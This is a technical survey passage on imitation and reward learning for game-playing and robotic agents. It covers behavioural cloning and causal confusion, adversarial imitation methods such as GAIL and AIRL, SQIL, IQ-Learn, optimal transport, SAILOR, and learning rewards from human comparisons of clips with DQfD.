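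Validating on held-out demonstrations does not reveal the fault, because the number predicts the action equally well in them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) confirms this in Pong, where accuracy on five held-out recordings did not track the score in play. In the paper's Pong tests without the added number, a clone trained with the score display visible played badly whether or not the display was there at test time, while a clone trained with it masked played well in both cases. Masking the score therefore protects a cloned policy, as it does a learned reward.

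Masking works only for cues that somebody has thought of. The method that the 2021 work introduces, OREO, hides objects at random instead, in two stages:

1. A network learns to compress each image into a grid of vectors, replace each vector with the nearest of 512 learned codes, and rebuild the image from the codes. Regions that show the same kind of object, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to receive the same code or similar ones.
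2. During cloning, each code has a 50% chance of being switched off for a given image. Every cell of the grid with that code then becomes zero, and the policy has to predict the action from what remains.

The loss on one pair $(o, a)$ is $-\log \pi(a \mid f(o) \odot M)$, where $f(o)$ is the grid of features, $M$ is the random mask of zeros and ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two cell by cell. Training also doubles the surviving values to keep the overall scale the same, and no mask is applied during play. Ordinary dropout, which switches off single cells at random, is weaker here because the policy can still identify a digit or a paddle from its remaining cells.

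The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, using games from the end of a DQN agent's training as demonstrations. OREO raised the mean human-normalised score from 73.2% for plain cloning to 105.6%, and beat plain cloning in 25 games. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a minority of games account for most of the gain in the mean. In Enduro the score rose from 241 to 523, and maps of the network's activity show that plain cloning had missed the approaching cars. DropBlock, a simpler method that hides random square patches of the feature grid, reached a mean of 91.7% and a median of 49.8%. Random hiding therefore explains much of the benefit, and hiding whole objects adds to it.

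OREO discourages the policy from depending on any one object, but it does not work out which objects cause the demonstrator's actions. In Breakout it lowered the score from 5.7 to 4.2, although the policies in these tests saw only a single frame and all played very badly.

A different causal problem arises when the demonstrator saw something the learner cannot see. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that cloning is not guaranteed to match the demonstrator if a hidden factor influences both the demonstrator's actions and the outcome. If a researcher masks the oxygen meter in Seaquest, for instance, the demonstrator will seem to surface at arbitrary moments, and hiding more of the image cannot fix this.

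### Cloning from video without actions

Most recordings of people playing games do not include the actions. Behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced in 2018, fills them in with an inverse model, a network that guesses which action led from one frame to the next:

1. The learner plays, at first at random, and records each frame $o_t$, its action $a_t$ and the following frame $o_{t+1}$.
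2. The inverse model trains on these records to maximise $\log p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})$.
3. The inverse model labels every pair of successive frames in the demonstrator's video with its best guess, $\hat a_t$.
4. A policy trains on the pairs $(o_t, \hat a_t)$ by ordinary cloning.

A variant then lets the new policy play, adds the results to the inverse model's data and repeats the steps.

Inferring an action from the frames before and after it is easier than choosing which action to take. If the paddle in Breakout has moved left between two frames, the player pressed left, and the inverse model can label the action without learning strategy. Some actions have no visible effect, such as pressing left when the paddle is already against the wall, but mislabeling them does little harm because the wrong action would have had the same effect. A bigger problem is that random play rarely gets far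 into a game, so the inverse model may have to label screens unlike any it was trained on.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that inverse models have become less common in research on learning from observation, but these models remain important for gameplay video. *Pixels to Play* (2025) describes a Minecraft project that trained an inverse model on human play with recorded actions, which avoids the weakness of random play, and used it to label online video for cloning. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labelled video came to 70,000 hours. Many robotics projects instead infer abstract codes for the change between frames, train a policy to predict the codes, and later map them to motor commands.

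### Large models cloned from gameplay

Magne and colleagues read the actions directly from videos in which players show a picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They collected 71,000 hours of such video and trained a network to read the controller, which it did with 96% accuracy per frame for the buttons. Models trained on all of the video did nothing too often, so the researchers kept only the stretches with an action in at least half of the time steps. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games.

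They then masked the controller in every image. Without the mask, the video would have recreated, on a much larger scale, the test that showed the previous action on the screen.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, had experienced players record their key presses and mouse movements for a model called Pixels2Play.

| | NitroGen | Pixels2Play |
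|---|---|---|
| Data | 40,000 hours of online video | More than 8,300 hours of commissioned play |
| Input | One frame, 256 by 256 pixels | Past frames, 192 by 192 pixels, and past actions |
| Output | 16 controller actions at a time | One keyboard and mouse action, 20 times a second |
| Parameters | 500 million | 150 million to 1.2 billion |

NitroGen completes some of the tasks in a test of ten commercial games without training specific to them, and does about equally well on fixed levels and on levels that the game generates anew each time. The clearest evidence that its data is useful comes from games left out of training. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 30 hours of a new 3D role-playing game and compared it with an identical network that started from scratch. The pretrained model's success rate was 52% higher in relative terms for combat and 25% higher for navigation, but only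 5% higher for tasks specific to that game.

Yue and colleagues say their best model is competitive with human play in games that need little planning. In their own simple shooting game, the largest model scored 37 (hits made minus hits taken) over three trials, while the smaller ones scored between 21 and 28. People who compared videos of the models playing Doom, Quake and two other games also preferred the larger ones. Less than 1% of the data is DAgger-style corrections, in which a person took over when the agent got stuck.

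Small differences between images caused problems at this scale too, as they had for Ibarz and colleagues in Atari. The training code and the playing code shrank the images with different functions. The results looked identical, but the agent played worse until the researchers made them match exactly.

More data lowered the prediction error in a regular way. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the test loss on $D$ frames follows

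$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

so each doubling of the data removes about 15% of the part of the loss that data can remove.

Yue and colleagues used two approaches to study whether scale also reduces causal confusion. They first built a toy driving problem in which the policy's inputs are whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is already on. The right policy brakes for obstacles and ignores the light, but an obstacle and a lit brake light usually occur together. Deeper networks learned the right policy faster, while a network with a single linear layer made no progress, even though a linear rule would solve the problem.

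The test of the full models replaced about half of the frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the prediction changed. If a model merely continues its past actions, its prediction will hardly change. The change grew with the size of the model and the amount of data, except when there were only 30 million frames.

This is good evidence that scale weakens one form of causal confusion, the copying of past actions, but it does not show that the models use the right parts of the image. A policy that read its actions off a number in the corner of the image would also score high on this measure, because it would react strongly to swapped frames. Evidence from robotics is less encouraging. Model size made no consistent difference in the camera-viewpoint tests of Gerigk and colleagues, and Park and Levine observe that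 more data does not necessarily make cloning less sensitive to the choice of input features.

### Memory

One reason to give a policy little history is the risk that it will copy past actions. Kanervisto and colleagues left out history for this reason, and NitroGen performed no better with more than one frame. But some tasks require memory, which cloning does not teach well.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot arm. At the start, a cue shows which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in. The arm waits, grasps, waits again and places the object. The policy therefore has to carry two bits of information through the first wait and one bit through the second. During the waits, the demonstrator does the same thing whatever the cue was, so the cloning loss at those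 steps does not directly train the network to remember it.

The policy had a small memory that could take one of 16 values. With camera images and waits of 20 steps, plain cloning learned to store the necessary information in only one of 16 training runs, and the arm succeeded in 14% of attempts. The researchers then added a second training task, predicting the demonstrator's action at a randomly chosen later step from the current image and memory, and phased it out before the end of training. With this task, 13 of 16 runs stored the information, and the success rate rose to 65%. The researchers had used half of these runs to choose the timing of the phase-out. In the other eight, which are the fairer test, the success rate rose from 8% to 57%.

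Most of the gain came from placing the object correctly, since even the plain clones usually grasped it from the right side. Imprecise control from images accounts for many of the remaining failures. In a separate maze task without images, the added training made the small memory work over longer delays, but it still failed at a length of 100 steps. An ordinary recurrent network with 128 memory units was more reliable at that length.

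## Matching the demonstrator's behaviour with a learned signal

A cloned policy has no training data for situations that the demonstrator never reached, so it may not recover from a mistake. Another approach lets the agent interact with the environment and rewards it for reaching the same situations as the demonstrator and acting the same way there. An agent that has drifted off course then gets more reward by returning, and it can learn how through reinforcement learning.

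*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a toy problem of three states and 100 steps. From the starting state, the agent moves with equal probability to a good state or to one that the demonstrator happened not to visit. One action in the unvisited state leads back to the good one. A policy cloned from the single demonstration averaged 54 points because it had no data on the unvisited state and learned the wrong action there. Two methods that reward the agent for matching the demonstrator averaged 100.

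### Generative adversarial imitation learning

To match behaviour, a method needs a description of it. The usual one is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that running a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, then ordinary reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, amounts to bringing the agent's occupancy measure close to the demonstrator's. A method can therefore try to match the occupancy measures directly. The match should not be exact, because a finite set of recordings leaves out most combinations of state and action, and the policy would have to avoid all of them.

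GAIL instead measures the mismatch with a discriminator. Let $D(o,a)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an observation and action came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, which makes no difference to the method.) The objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[\log D(o,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(o,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

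where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy. Ho and Ermon set its weight $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy plays several episodes.
2. The discriminator's weights move a little in the direction that raises $D$ on the demonstrator's data and lowers it on the policy's.
3. Each step of the policy's play receives the reward $-\log(1 - D(o,a))$.
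4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these rewards, limiting how far it can change at once.

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is $D = \rho_{\text{demo}}/(\rho_{\text{demo}} + \rho_\pi)$. If the demonstrator does something three times as often as the agent, $D$ is 0.75 and the reward is $-\log 0.25 = 1.386$. If the agent does it three times as often as the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.288. The agent therefore shifts towards behaviour it shows less often than the demonstrator does. Once the agent matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns a reward of 0.693.

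Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid task, it matched the expert exactly with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Training with GAIL took about as much practice as training the expert from the true reward. The policies received measurements such as joint angles, so these results do not cover images.

### Recovering a reward that can be reused

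GAIL produces a policy but no lasting reward, because a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere cannot tell good behaviour from bad. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward survives training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), fixes its form as

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

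Here $s'$ is the next state, $f$ is a network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log \pi$. When the policy matches the demonstrator and $D$ is 0.5, $f$ equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, so $f$ is still higher for actions the demonstrator is more likely to take.

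That quantity is a poor reward for other environments, because it says which action the demonstrator would take and leaves out the reason. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ are called shaping. When summed over an episode, they cancel except at the first and last states, so shaping cannot change which policy is best in the environment where the agent trains. But it can matter when the environment changes, because a shaped reward may favour each step along a familiar route and mislead the agent once a wall blocks that route. With a separate network for shaping, $g$ can represent the goal. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states satisfy a certain condition.

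"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested whether a reward learned in one environment could train a new policy in another. In a maze whose wall had moved, only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. An agent trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl with its hind legs and scored 130.3, while the policy GAIL had learned on the intact robot scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the learned reward transferred only in part. When the environment stayed the same, AIRL and GAIL did about equally well.

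### Comparing successive frames instead of actions

GAIL and AIRL both need the demonstrator's actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) removes this requirement by giving the discriminator a state and its successor, $D(s,s')$, instead of a state and an action. The rest of the training loop stays the same. The method, GAIfO, treats actions with the same effect as equivalent, which suits Atari games, where many joystick inputs do nothing.

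The successor state matters because a single state does not show the direction of movement. A hopping robot passes through similar poses on the way up and down, so an agent could match the poses without hopping properly. In the version for images, the policy receives the last four greyscale frames, and the discriminator receives the previous, current and next frames.

Torabi and colleagues tested this version on simulated bodies and pendulums, with ten trials per setting. GAIfO did far better than behavioural cloning from observation, which must first guess the actions, and better than a method that rewards the agent for looking like the demonstrator at the same moment in the video. It performed worse than the demonstrator, which had trained on exact measurements of the body, but matched an agent that learned from images with the true reward. This suggests that seeing only images limited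 GAIfO's performance more than lacking the true reward did.

This success may be partly because the same simulator rendered the demonstrator's and the agent's images, so they differed in little except behaviour. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that GAIfO has more trouble when the physics differ, since the agent may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's transitions at all. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) builds on GAIfO to address this problem for agents whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's.

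### Why discriminators fail on pixels

A discriminator can use any difference between two sets of images, including ones unrelated to the task. For example, the mismatch in score-blanking that ruined some of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents would let a discriminator identify the source of every frame from the score area alone. Even without such a mismatch, a large network can memorise a few thousand demonstration frames and classify everything else as the agent's.

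The discriminator then gives almost the same output for everything the agent does. Suppose it assigns $D = 0.001$ to clumsy play and $D = 0.002$ to much better play. The rewards $-\log(1-D)$ are 0.001 and 0.002, too close together to guide learning. A less certain discriminator that gave 0.4 and 0.5 would produce rewards of 0.511 and 0.693. AIRL's formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, keeps the rewards apart even when $D$ is tiny, but the ranking of the agent's frames then depends on whatever detail separates the two sources.

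The objective has the same problem. Without the entropy term, its value is $-2\log 2 \approx -1.386$ when the two sources match and 0 when a discriminator can separate them perfectly. If the two sets of images do not overlap, the value stays at 0 whether the agent plays terribly or nearly as well as the demonstrator. The objective therefore provides no gradient for improving the policy until some of the agent's images become indistinguishable from the demonstrator's.

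A common remedy is a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing its output sharply between similar inputs. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) reports scores for GAIfO with and without the penalty on simulated bodies. In a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the penalty raised the score from 4.9 to 856.2. In a running task, giving the discriminator two frames instead of one made its job easier but, without the penalty, made its reward less useful, and the score fell from 607.6 to 5.5. With the penalty, both versions scored above 920.

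Another weakness is that the discriminator reduces a whole image to a single number. According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), this discards much of the detail in a demonstration video, and some newer methods score separate patches of the image for a finer signal.

### Adversarial learning on Catcher and Enduro

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) studied these failures in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*. They first adapted AIRL to images with as few changes as possible. They used convolutional networks of a kind common in Atari work for both the policy and the reward, and gave the reward network the action as well as the image features. They also replaced the original reinforcement learning algorithm with PPO, which does better on Atari when the reward is known. This baseline, CNN-AIRL, never beat random play in an Atari game.

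They then made three changes:

- **More data for the discriminator.** AIRL trains its discriminator on the policy's latest batch of play, which was only 1,024 steps long here. Tucker and colleagues kept several earlier batches as well, with an equal amount of demonstration data, to make memorising harder.
- **Reward normalisation.** The learned reward changes whenever the discriminator does, which upsets the policy's estimates of future reward. After each round of discriminator training, they shifted and rescaled the rewards to a fixed mean and spread.
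- **A compressed image.** They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from it. The reward network received the list in place of the image, while the policy still received the full image.

Tucker and colleagues justify the normalisation by arguing that shifting and rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. For the shift, this holds only if all episodes are the same length.

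Ordinary autoencoders often erased the ball in Pong because it covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the average error. Because Atari games use only a few colours, Tucker and colleagues had their network assign each pixel to one of several classes, roughly one per type of object. Each class has its own average brightness and spread, which the network learns along with the assignments by maximising the likelihood of the observed pixels. The average error stayed about the same, but the ball was much sharper. The training frames came from random play.

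The demonstrations were eight episodes by a PPO agent trained on the true reward. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to matching the demonstrator. The larger dataset helped most, while the autoencoder made no difference, perhaps because the images were so simple. Results varied widely between runs.

Enduro is harder, with bends, collisions, and colours that change during the race. The demonstrator scored over 400 points and the baseline scored none, the same as random play. With the larger dataset, the agents scored some points, with or without the autoencoder. They learned to accelerate and stay on the road but kept hitting other cars.

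To check whether the discriminator had memorised the demonstrations, Tucker and colleagues showed it new episodes by the same demonstrator and counted how often it classified them as the agent's. A discriminator that cannot separate the two sources would do this half the time, and higher rates indicate overfitting. Larger datasets lowered the rate sharply in both games. In Enduro, the autoencoder lowered it even more. The discriminator overfitted less with 1,024 compressed frames than with over 16,000 raw ones.

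Even so, dataset size affected the Enduro scores more than the autoencoder did, so overfitting cannot fully explain the failure. Tucker and colleagues suggest that another cause is that an autoencoder is trained to preserve the entire image, including details irrelevant to the reward.

### Fixed rewards

Training a discriminator on images can be difficult, so it may be better to do without one. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) gives every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step the agent takes itself a reward of 0. These rewards don't depend on what an image contains, so no network has to compute them.

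SQIL learns a Q-function, $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ on observation $o$. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q(o,a)}$. Each training batch is half demonstration steps and half the agent's own, and training reduces the squared gap between $Q(o,a)$ and the target

$$r + \gamma V(o'), \qquad V(o') = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(o',a')}$$

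where $o'$ is the next observation and $r$ is 1 or 0. The second term of the target is what teaches recovery. When an action takes the agent from an unfamiliar screen to one in the demonstrations, its own reward is 0, but $V(o')$ is high, so the action gets a high value too.

Reddy and colleagues tested this explanation in a lunar landing game with numerical inputs, starting the craft in positions that the demonstrations did not cover. SQIL landed in 89% of attempts. The rate fell to 41% with $\gamma = 0$, which meant the agent ignored future rewards. It was 47% when data from random play replaced data from the agent's own play, and 12% with no data from play.

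Another experiment tested recovery with image observations in a car racing game. The demonstrations always began with the car facing along the track, but in one version of the test, the agents began with the car turned sideways.

| Method | Usual start | Car turned sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −68 | −21 |
| Behavioural cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Demonstrator | 704 | 480 |

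The cloned policy tended to drive straight into the grass, while SQIL learned to make a tight turn back onto the road. GAIL failed even from the usual start, where cloning was almost perfect. GAIL and SQIL used the same reinforcement learning algorithm here, so the discriminator's reward is the likely cause of GAIL's failure.

The Atari results are less clear. With 20 demonstrations per game, SQIL beat cloning and GAIL in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. But this version of GAIL included a correction for the way episodes end, because the original reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive and so favours staying alive. Without the correction, GAIL beat SQIL in Breakout and did about as well in Space Invaders, two games in which staying alive is a good strategy. A learned reward can produce high scores for reasons unrelated to what was learned about the game.

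SQIL's rewards are also never negative, so the same suspicion could apply to it. Reddy and colleagues reply that SQIL also does well in the landing game, where success means ending the episode.

### A single Q-function

SQIL has a theoretical flaw that grows as the agent improves. Good behaviour gets a reward of 1 in the demonstrations but 0 when the agent does the same thing, so its average reward falls as the agent learns to copy it. Training on equal amounts of demonstration and agent data keeps this average from dropping below one half, but Reddy and colleagues have no proof that SQIL eventually matches the demonstrator. Garg and colleagues argue that the changing reward can make training unstable near the end.

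Their own method, IQ-Learn, also trains a single Q-function but derives the reward from it. Rearranging SQIL's target gives the reward that a Q-function implies for any step:

$$r(o,a,o') = Q(o,a) - \gamma V(o')$$

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. The Q-function also determines the best policy for that reward, so the policy and the reward don't have to be trained against each other, as they are in GAIL. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. The policy picks the first with probability $e^2/(e^2+e) = 0.731$. If that action leads to an observation with $V(o') = 1.5$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is $2 - 0.99 \times 1.5 = 0.515$.

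Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[r - \frac{r^2}{4\alpha}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(o_0)]$$

where $r$ is the implied reward, $o_0$ is the first observation of an episode and $\alpha$ is a constant. The objective raises the implied reward of the demonstrator's steps, and the squared term keeps it from growing without limit. The last term holds down the value of behaviour in general, so that the demonstrator's actions stand out. In practice, Garg and colleagues estimate the last term from an equal mix of demonstration steps and the agent's own.

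They trained IQ-Learn on six Atari games, with 20 demonstrations per game from trained DQN agents.

| Game | IQ-Learn | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 | 21 |
| Breakout | 320 | 376 |
| Space Invaders | 807 | 823 |
| Beam Rider | 3,025 | 4,295 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 | 2,393 |
| Q*bert | 12,940 | 11,496 |

These scores are close to the demonstrator's except in Beam Rider, where IQ-Learn reached 70%. IQ-Learn trained for about 300,000 steps, while GAIL still played almost at random after a million. The demonstrators were trained agents, so the results do not show that IQ-Learn would copy human players equally well.

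The implied reward is less accurate than the policy. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.99 for a simulated hopping robot with numerical inputs but only 0.67 in Pong. The implied reward also depends on how the environment responds to actions, so it does not transfer easily to a changed environment. AIRL's split into $g$ and $h$ addresses this problem.

### Optimal transport

Another way to avoid a discriminator is to compare whole trajectories with a fixed formula. Optimal transport treats the frames of the agent's trajectory as equal piles of earth and the frames of the demonstration as equal holes, and finds the cheapest way to fill the holes. Moving earth costs more when two frames are less alike. If $C_{t,t'}$ is the cost between the agent's frame $t$ and the demonstrator's frame $t'$, and $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the amount moved under the cheapest plan, the reward is

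$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} C_{t,t'}\,\mu^*_{t,t'}$$

Suppose a demonstration has two frames, A and B, separated by a distance of 1. An agent that visits A and then B has an earth mover's distance of 0 from the demonstration. An agent that stays at A has a distance of 0.5, because half of its mass must be moved to B. The agent therefore cannot earn the full reward by staying at an easy part of the demonstration.

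*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) combines this reward with cloning in a method called regularized optimal transport (ROT). ROT computes the costs from image features taken from a slowly updated copy of the policy's own image network, because features that change quickly would make the reward unstable.

The policy starts as a clone of the demonstrations. Training it further on the new reward alone soon destroys what the clone has learned, because the value estimates that guide training are still poor. ROT therefore keeps the cloning loss and adjusts its weight automatically. The weight is the fraction of recent observations on which the Q-function assigns a higher value to the original clone's action than to the current policy's, so it falls as the policy improves on the clone.

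Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on 20 simulated tasks with image inputs, using between one and 50 demonstrations per task. On average, ROT reached 90% of the demonstrator's performance 7.8 times faster than the strongest earlier methods. The speedup was 8.7 times on the DeepMind Control Suite and 8.9 times on Meta-World, a set of robot arm tasks, but only 2.1 times on three other robotics tasks.

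Part of this advantage comes from starting with a cloned policy, which the earlier methods did not do. When Haldar and colleagues gave an adversarial method the same start and the same cloning loss, it improved but still learned more slowly than ROT on average. On a real robot arm, with 14 tasks, one human demonstration per task and an hour of practice, ROT succeeded in 90.1% of attempts from varied starting positions, compared with 36.1% for plain cloning and 14.6% for the adversarial method. Each task had a fixed goal, which favours a reward based on similarity to a single recording. If the target had moved between attempts, similarity to the demonstration would not have indicated success.

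### Matching inside a learned world model

More recent work returns to the discriminator but applies it to the latent states of a world model instead of to pixels. A world model is a network that compresses each observation into a short code, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator on these codes and use it to correct a cloned policy while the robot is working.

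Their system, SAILOR, starts from a diffusion policy, a type of cloned policy that produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. The cloned policy first practises, and its attempts and the demonstrations together train the world model and a reward model, $R(z)$, which scores a latent state $z$. The reward model minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[R(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[R(z)]$$

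with an added gradient penalty. Unlike GAIL's reward, the score is not a function of a probability, so it does not flatten out when the two sources are easy to separate. The penalty stops the model from inflating the gap through tiny differences.

When the robot acts, SAILOR searches for a better plan:

1. The cloned policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. A planner draws many random corrections to the proposal, and the world model predicts the latent states that each corrected plan would produce.
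3. The reward model scores those states, and another network estimates the reward that would follow after the plan ends.
4. The planner draws new corrections near the ones that scored best, and repeats the process several times.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the resulting plan and starts again with a new image.

The networks that estimate later reward are often wrong about unfamiliar states, so SAILOR trains five of them and lowers the estimate when their outputs differ. It also periodically retrains the cloned policy on the planner's corrected actions. This works like DAgger, with the planner replacing the human expert.

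Across 12 robot manipulation tasks from three benchmarks, and with three different amounts of demonstration data, SAILOR consistently outperformed diffusion policies cloned from the same demonstrations. Giving the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations did not close the gap, but only SAILOR had been able to practise. SAILOR also needed much less practice than inverse reinforcement learning methods that update a diffusion policy directly. This second comparison is more informative about the world model because both sides practise.

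SAILOR's latent states have some of the same limits as those of Tucker and colleagues' autoencoder. Its world model also learns to reconstruct the image, so the latent states can retain irrelevant details that a discriminator might use. Unlike the autoencoder, the world model must also predict the effects of actions, and it trains on the demonstrations and the agent's latest attempts instead of on random play. It is therefore accurate mainly near those trajectories, where the planner searches for corrections.

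Jain and colleagues note that another group applied similar ideas to real robots in 2025. That system selected among types of behaviour its base policy could already produce, whereas SAILOR can change the actions themselves.

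## Learning a reward from comparisons of clips

Cloning and matching both need a demonstrator. Christiano and colleagues instead trained Atari agents entirely on comparisons of short clips from the agents' own play.

### The basic loop

Three processes run at the same time and feed into one another:

1. The policy plays the game, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
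2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. It ignores the pairs that the person could not judge.

As the policy improves, it reaches new parts of the game, and the next labels cover those parts too.

Each Atari clip lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which the time people took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length.

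The first 500 comparisons used clips from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on them before the policy began to learn, because a policy that follows an untrained reward model may learn bad behavior that later training can't reverse. Later labels came less and less often, and the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 so that new labels would still affect it.

The contractors who gave the labels first played the game for five minutes. They were told to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. They were to treat a clip that showed the agent dying as bad, but one that began after the death as average play. These rules suit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the value of a clip is the sum of the rewards inside it.

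### Results without demonstrations

Christiano and colleagues tested seven games with 5,500 human labels each, and also with labels from a synthetic oracle. With 3,300 oracle labels, the agents came close to or matched agents trained on the real score in Beam Rider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert they learned more slowly but eventually came near that level, and in Space Invaders and Breakout they never reached it.

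Human labels usually worked about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, with two exceptions. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, human labels worked better than the real score. An agent that explores at random rarely manages to pass another car, so it learns little from the score, but the labellers rewarded any progress towards passing. The human results come from a single run per game, so small differences mean little.

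The labels were cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing.

They also taught an agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro, which the game does not reward. Training took about 1,300 labels and four million frames. The agent kept almost exactly even for much of each episode, although changes in the background disrupted this. The task has no score, so the result was judged from videos. The researchers gave the labels themselves.

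Another experiment collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Early in training, the agent loses many points and wins few, so early labels can cover only part of the reward.

### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

People can only compare clips of what the agent does, and in a game like Montezuma's Revenge an untrained agent almost never does anything useful. More labels cannot fix this, but demonstrations can show the agent where to go.

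Ibarz and colleagues did this with Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues designed for agents that do receive the score. Like SQIL, DQfD learns a Q-function, $Q(o,a)$. The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then starts to play and trains on a mixture of its own experience and the demonstrations, which it never deletes from memory.

Ordinary Q-learning fails on demonstrations alone. A recording shows one action per screen, so nothing in the data corrects the network's arbitrary values for the other 17. The Q-learning target uses the highest value on the next screen, which may be one of these arbitrary values, and training then spreads the error to earlier screens. DQfD prevents this with a margin loss:

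$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E, a) \right] - Q(o, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and a fixed positive margin for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, the demonstrator moved left, and the Q-values are 2 for left, 1.5 for right and 1 for staying put. With the margin added, the values are 2, 2.5 and 2, so the loss is $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. The loss falls to zero only when the Q-value for left is at least 1 higher than that of any other action. The margin loss makes the policy imitate the demonstrator, while the Q-learning losses keep the values consistent from one step to the next, so that reinforcement learning can improve on them later.

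When DQfD learned from the real score, it outperformed pure imitation in 39 of 42 games and beat the tester's best recorded game in 14. Pure imitation did worse than the tester in every game.

### Training with demonstrations and comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues replaced the real score in DQfD with a reward model trained on comparisons. The full procedure has six steps:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations for 20,000 batches. The reward model is still untrained and predicts small random values, so the policy learns mainly from the margin loss.
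2. This policy plays the game, and a program picks 500 pairs of 25-step clips for the annotator to label.
3. In some experiments, the program also pairs each of these 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and marks the demonstration as better. This adds 1,000 automatic labels at no human cost.
4. The reward model trains on the labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations for another 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
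6. The policy plays 100,000 steps, the annotator labels new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

Step 6 adds 6,300 labels to the first 500. The labelling rate after $T$ steps is roughly proportional to $5{,}000{,}000/(5{,}000{,}000 + T)$, or about 50 labels per round at the start and five at the end. Half of the 6,300 labels arrive within the first 12 million steps. Other experiments divided all the label counts by two, four or six, and the smallest schedule had 1,133 labels.

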